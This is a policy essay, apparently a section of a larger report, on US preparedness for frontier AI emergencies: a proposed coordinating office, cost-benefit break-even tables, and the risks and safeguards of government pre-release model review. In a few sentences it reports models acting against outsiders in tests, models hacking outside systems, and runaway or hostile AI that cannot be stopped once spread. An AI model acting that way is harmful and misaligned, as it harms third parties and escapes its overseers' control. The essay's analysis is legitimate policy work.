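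The office considers all biological threats, including those that no other agency covers. It clarifies which department does what, oversees drills and advises on cooperation with other countries. Its director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness. A similar office for AI could do the same for dangers for which no agency is now clearly responsible. The unit that Wasil and colleagues propose would also forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers in an emergency.

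Wasil acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models. The government already regulates dangerous biological research, whereas private companies build the most powerful AI systems. Pandemics are also more alike than AI emergencies such as a stolen model or a runaway one, so an AI office would need a wider mix of staff.

A permanent office would still improve on the task force, because it could track whether departments had corrected the weaknesses found in each exercise, a step that was missing after the Hurricane Pam exercise. But an adviser cannot command other departments either, and Congress cannot make a president listen. The office would need the president's backing, or a law specifying who takes charge in each kind of emergency.

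### The cost test

Preparation pays for itself, on average, if

p × f × L > C,

where p is the probability of a disaster in a given year, f is the share of the loss that preparation averts, L is the loss without preparation, and C is the yearly cost.

Suppose that preparation costs $500 million a year, far more than the $10 million Congress now gives CAISSI. The disaster would cost $100 billion, somewhat less than the damage from Katrina, and preparation would avert 10% of that, or $10 billion. The break-even probability is then

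p = C / (f × L) = $0.5 billion / $10 billion = 5% a year.

The programme is worth its cost if such a disaster would happen more often than about once every 20 years. The loss can include deaths as well as damage. If each life is valued at about $13 million, close to the figure US transport officials have used in recent years, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to roughly 7,700 deaths.

The answer changes a lot with the other assumptions. The table gives the yearly probability above which a $500 million programme is worthwhile.

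| Loss from the disaster | Preparation averts 1% | Preparation averts 10% | Preparation averts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$10 billion** | Never worthwhile | 50% | 17% |
| **$100 billion** | 50% | 5% | 1.7% |
| **$1 trillion** | 5% | 0.5% | 0.17% |

If a plan averts half as much of the loss, the disaster must be twice as likely to justify the same spending, so a weak plan may not be worth its cost even when the danger is real. The 10% is an assumption, and none of the earlier disasters provides a figure for AI. The size of the loss is also uncertain. CNAS would add the harm from a public backlash, since it believes the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back by decades.

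The test is more useful for single measures than for a whole programme, because one good measure can make a programme pass even if another is useless. The coordinator that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for warnings from AI companies would cost $8 million a year. If it averted 1% of a $100 billion loss, the break-even probability would be 0.8%. A $500 million programme that averted the same 1% would need a probability of 50%.

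The probability of a disaster is the hardest number to agree on. According to Wasil and colleagues, Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026, but that statement is not a yearly probability of an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to put numbers on their predictions.

Experience doesn't narrow the range much. If the risk was the same each year, four years without a $100 billion AI disaster would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53%, by the reasoning evaluators use for a run of failed tests. But the models changed greatly over that time, so the record is even less informative about next year.

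Two officials might agree that the loss would be $100 billion and that the programme would reduce it by 10%, but disagree about the yearly probability of the loss. One puts it at 10% and expects the programme to save $1 billion a year. The other puts it at 0.1% and expects it to save $10 million. They reach opposite conclusions using the same formula, and they have no agreed way to decide who is right. But both should support the $8 million coordinator if they believe it would avert 10% of the loss, because its break-even probability would be 0.08%, which is below both of their estimates.

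The case for preparing is harder to assess when the possible loss is very large. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that societies probably underinvest in AI safety, and that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. If the loss were $100 trillion and preparation averted 10% of it, a yearly probability of 0.005% would justify the $500 million programme. Current evidence cannot show whether the true probability is higher or lower. The 10% would also be very doubtful, because researchers have found no reliable way to stop a hostile AI system once it has spread around the world. The budget is easier to defend using a disaster on the scale of Katrina or COVID-19, because people can at least debate the estimates.

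The formula also leaves out any harm that preparation itself might do, which officials would have to add to the cost. But they may reasonably pay more than what preparation would save on average in order to avoid a catastrophe, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

### Spending on present harms

A programme can be worth its cost and still be a worse use of money than something else. AI already causes harm through fraud, fake sexual images and false information, and the people harmed could fairly ask why an emergency that may never happen should come first. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that the argument against aggressive safety laws on the grounds that AI is a normal technology does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

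Programmes against present harms have an advantage in the cost test because the probability of those harms is already 100%. If fraud cost $20 billion a year, a programme that cut it by 2.5% would save $500 million every year, as much as the disaster programme would save on average if the yearly probability of disaster were 5%. The fraud programme's managers could also check within a year or two whether it was working.

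The two aims overlap more than the objection suggests. A rural hospital that repairs its software faster is safer from both today's criminals and future AI models. Disease surveillance also detects ordinary flu. The Singapore Consensus argues that managing current harms teaches people how to handle greater ones later, and gives the cyberthreats that followed Mythos as an example. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been clearer that resilience helps with diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

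Some preparation has no such overlap. Testing whether a model can help build a pathogen does nothing for a victim of fraud, and neither does keeping a reserve of experts with security clearances for a crisis. The value of these measures depends on the emergencies they might prevent or shorten, but most of them are fairly cheap. Even the $100 million that one draft bill would authorise for CAISSI is a fifth of the cost of the programme in the example.

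The overlapping work is likely to need much more money, and no single organisation has enough reason to pay for all of it. Bengio and colleagues note that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each party tends to underinvest. A hospital that repairs its systems pays the full cost, but the repairs also protect its suppliers and neighbouring hospitals from attacks that could spread through its network. Federal funding for those repairs would reduce present harm even if the emergency never happened.

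## Whether preparation could itself do harm

Some people accept that AI could cause a disaster but worry about what the government will do to prevent one. Few of them object to repairing hospital software, screening DNA orders or rehearsing an emergency. Nearly all their objections concern the review of models before release and the powers officials could use to enforce it.

A better design could answer most of these objections, because they are about delay, secrecy or unchecked discretion. Two problems would remain under any design. Officials who learn that a model is dangerous will want to act, whether or not the law lets them, and an agency that holds a powerful model for testing can also use it.

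### Review as a licence

David Sacks phoned Trump on the morning of 21 May and reportedly argued that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who recount the call in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the executive order but take this worry seriously. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute was less alarmed by the final text. Its *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* praised the order for rejecting licensing but warned of a growing government role in choosing frontier models and trusted partners.

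In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht explains how the hardening could happen without a new law. Once the NSA sees models first, its officials can prolong the tests or take a few extra days to return a company's call, and a company that fears something worse will wait.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small preview on 26 June and waited to launch it broadly until the administration cleared it on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the review voluntary "in name only". OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

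But officials did not finish the framework until August. The GPT-5.6 delay and the Fable shutdown therefore also support Frazier and Rozenshtein, who replied to Sacks that without a settled process, officials would seek access through back channels and set terms case by case, then write panicked rules after an attack.

Delaying a model's release can cost its developer money. Dean Ball, the main White House drafter of the AI Action Plan, points out that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). If that period is three months and its end date is fixed, a 30-day delay takes away a third of it. The loss is smaller if officials test the model while the company is still preparing its launch, or if its rivals face the same wait.

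A shorter review also needs fewer testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that pace, officials would be reviewing about six models at a time if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30.

Another concern is the effect on smaller developers. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from groups including Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left, warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them. Publishing the framework would remove their information advantage, but they could still spread the cost of secure facilities and detailed access logs over more customers. The government could reduce that cost for smaller developers by lending them a secure place to test.

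### Delay and China

People who object that review would help China assume that it would slow American companies, that Chinese companies face no similar burden, and that the resulting loss matters more than the added safety. Trump gave this reason for postponing the order in May, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

A short review would not reduce the American lead by much. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models. If every American release had come 30 days later, the gap between released models would have been about seven months. American companies could have kept developing their next models during those 30 days.

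China also reviews models before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that public-facing AI services there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, which shows that a fast-moving industry can operate under compulsory review. But the assessments also enforce controls on content, so they are not proof that China tests for the dangers that worry Washington. Ball's impression is that the Chinese state has so far worried more about jobs than about catastrophes.

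Sudden restrictions may help China more than a predictable wait does. The day after the export-control order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could run it across borders. Five Democratic senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the share price of one Chinese developer under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the order. They also argued that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available will make plans that don't depend on it.

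Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, and about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Their article appeared less than three weeks after the order, so most of that growth must have had causes other than the order, such as price. The evidence supports fixed rules and advance notice more than it supports no review.

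### Powers turned against critics

The case against giving officials emergency powers is based on how this administration has treated companies it dislikes. A federal court in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also describes hypothetical abuses, though there is no evidence so far that they have happened. In its examples, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while a competitor backed by the president's family released its own.

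The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Officials took Fable 5 off the market without a legal power designed for that purpose, so refusing to create one would not have stopped them. A new law would protect companies only if its limits also covered orders made under older laws, as the center proposes.

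Courts can check abuse, but they are slow. The California ruling came six months after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, whereas the export-control order lasted 18 days. A company that wins in court after six months has already lost the sales, and its competitors have seen the consequences of resisting.

### Classified tests

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball says he fears a future in which intelligence officials use secret standards to test models that the public does not know exist. He thinks a society works out how to handle a new ability through millions of people reacting to it, and that a small group with little experience of AI will make brittle decisions even if its members are honest. Guariglia (2026), of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that secrecy about the government's own use of AI also keeps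 lawmakers from learning when models make mistakes.

An opinion column in Semafor replies that critics overestimate what the government is hiding. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the review mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If so, the public should not treat the review as a safety check.

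Officials can keep the tests secret and still publish the rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes that the government publish the kinds of ability that bring a model under the rules, along with yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were.

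Publishing a threshold can make it easier to evade. If the threshold is an amount of computing, a developer can stay just below it and add dangerous abilities through later training. De Mooy would therefore use such a number only to decide which models need a closer look. She also wants immediate notice of every restriction, but a foreign state could use those notices to work out whose weights are worth stealing, and yearly totals would reveal much less.

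### False assurance

After the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A customer could reasonably take this to mean the model was safe. Less than four weeks later, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, acted against outsiders in AISI's tests. The approval may still have been right, because AISI had switched off filters that ordinary customers cannot remove. But the approval concerned one weakness in those filters, so it was little evidence of how the model would behave without them.

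A passed test can mislead in other ways. The America First Policy Institute says that undisclosed models available only to company staff are a loophole in government testing. De Mooy writes that some risks come from several agents sharing tools and data, so a test of one model can miss those risks.

Without the tests, customers would rely on the developer's own assurances, so abolishing them would not solve the problem. It would be more useful to report narrow results. Officials could say that a particular version fell below the hacking threshold on a given date, and forbid companies to advertise this as a safety certificate. De Mooy instead suggests letting companies say they have completed the review, as an incentive to take part. That might attract more companies while also encouraging the public to read too much into the review.

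### Companies shaping the rules

Critics worry that companies will write the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The government depends on developers for models and expertise, and people move between government and industry jobs. About eleven months after the Action Plan appeared, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team. OpenAI was also reportedly considering giving the government a 5% stake, according to the Center for AI Safety. The government would then profit from the successful launch of a model that its own employees had reviewed.

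Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody will trust the six companies in the September accord if they define safety themselves. He expects them to measure whether AI can develop itself, how controllable it is, and how capable it is in hacking, biology and chemistry. These are sensible subjects, but a list drawn up by developers could leave out harms such as leaks of personal data.

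Excluding companies would make the tests worse, since their engineers know best how to get a model to perform. Officials can limit the companies' influence by publishing what the companies say about draft rules and inviting comments from others. Public consultation usually takes months, so it would work for the rules but not for an emergency order. Leicht also wants independent evaluators to grow quickly enough to become better at testing than the NSA, though their independence would depend on who pays them.

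### Attack and surveillance

A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to the NSA for attack as well as defence. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in the spring (eWeek, *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*). In September its cybersecurity chief said AI would make tasks that take analysts days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

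The speed of AI analysis matters for privacy because the government already holds more data than its analysts can read. Just Security argues that officials' promises not to use AI for mass domestic surveillance do not cover the records of Americans' movements and contacts that agencies buy from commercial brokers. Tech Policy Press points out that the June order does not mention privacy or civil liberties.

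Some companies have set contractual limits on how the government uses their models. An OpenAI researcher wrote in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that the company's agreement with the Pentagon rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data, and that OpenAI would not work with the NSA for the time being. Ball cites reports that the NSA has honoured Anthropic's similar limits. But the public cannot enforce a contract it is not party to, and the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for insisting on those limits. OpenAI has since joined a review in which the NSA gets early access to models.

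The danger that an agency will misuse a model's hacking skills would exist without any preparation, because the agency can buy the model once it is on sale. Reviewing the model before release adds a head start of up to 30 days and a reason to keep newly found software flaws secret. Congress could allow the NSA to use a model under review only for testing and defence, require it to report flaws to the software's maker, and have an inspector general check its logs. These limits would prevent the NSA from using the model against foreign targets for up to a month. The inspector general might also miss violations, because testing a model's hacking skills looks much like preparing an attack.

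### What safeguards cost

De Mooy and the Center for American Progress propose most of the safeguards below.

| Safeguard | Objections it helps to answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Published criteria** | Secrecy, favouring large firms | Developers can aim just below the threshold |
| **Time limit, then release by default** | Licensing, delay and China | Testers may run out of time on a dangerous model |
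| **Written reasons and a fast appeal** | Abuse of power | Takes officials' time during an emergency |
| **Automatic expiry** | Abuse of power, licensing | A restriction may lapse while the danger remains |
| **Reports to Congress, yearly statistics** | Secrecy, abuse of power | Some staff time and a small loss of secrecy |
| **Separate tester and decision-maker** | False assurance, industry influence | Several days, unless they work in parallel |
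| **Limits on the agency's use of models** | Attack and surveillance | Intelligence agencies lose their head start |

The June order already leaves companies free to release a model after the review, so release by default would add less risk than it seems to. A written rule would mainly stop officials from prolonging a review informally. If they still believed the model was dangerous, they would have to cite a legal power and give their reasons. The review period should start only when the company has handed over everything the testers need. Otherwise, a company could use up the time by answering slowly.

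An emergency order can't wait for a trial, but the law could make it expire after 14 days unless a panel of security-cleared judges confirmed it. Two weeks should be enough for the government to document a real danger. Under this rule, the order against Anthropic would have lapsed on 26 June, four days before the government withdrew it, unless the judges had confirmed it. To get that confirmation, the Commerce Department would have had to show them its evidence, which Anthropic says the company received only verbally.

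An expiry date is also a stronger check than the congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally been able to overturn an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. With an expiry date, officials must win support to continue a restriction, and its opponents do not need a two-thirds majority to end it.

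All these safeguards are weak if they exist only in an executive order, because the president who issued it can change it. The five senators therefore asked for a public framework in law. Officials who see a frightening result would feel pressure to act under any safeguard, but a legal, temporary way to act would make them less tempted to improvise.

### Voluntary measures and binding rules

Other critics think the government is doing too little. They fear that politicians can appear to act by adopting voluntary measures that companies are free to ignore. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found that the June order showed little willingness to regulate and put the administration at odds with most of the public. In a 2026 Pew survey that the Center for AI Safety cites, 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

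Compulsory testing has supporters in both parties. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies called for it in May. In June, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Dario Amodei endorsed binding tests, with the government able to block unsafe releases as it can with new drugs. In October, senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

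The September accord is the best evidence that voluntary measures can displace binding ones, because Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed it, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company's promise to police itself is worth less if managers can overrule the people responsible for doing so.

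Yet the pressure for laws has not faded. Cantwell and Rounds made their demand about two weeks after the accord, and Congress had three major proposals before it by early December. Nobody can know whether one would have passed without the accord. But a binding rule would need people who can test models and interpret the results, and voluntary programmes can train them while Congress debates. Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that this administration treats voluntary review as the limit of what it will do rather than a minimum.

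Leicht gives people who fear government power a reason to want a law soon. When Congress acts late and in a panic, he argues, it tends to give the executive more power, as it did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. A modest law passed before a disaster could contain limits that nobody would have the patience to negotiate afterwards.

Some critics reject approval systems as too permissive. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason magazine. Supporters of a ban think that nobody can make such AI safe enough to approve, and that better emergency plans would therefore only make a reckless project look responsible. If they are right about the danger, their objection is serious, because containment might well fail.

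A ban on self-improving AI would still need a definition that inspectors could apply. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, asks whether such a ban would cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software. He finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria. If the companies did, they would again be regulating themselves. The government could set the criteria instead, but it would need testers who can examine a model inside the company, and it would need the same skills to enforce a ban.
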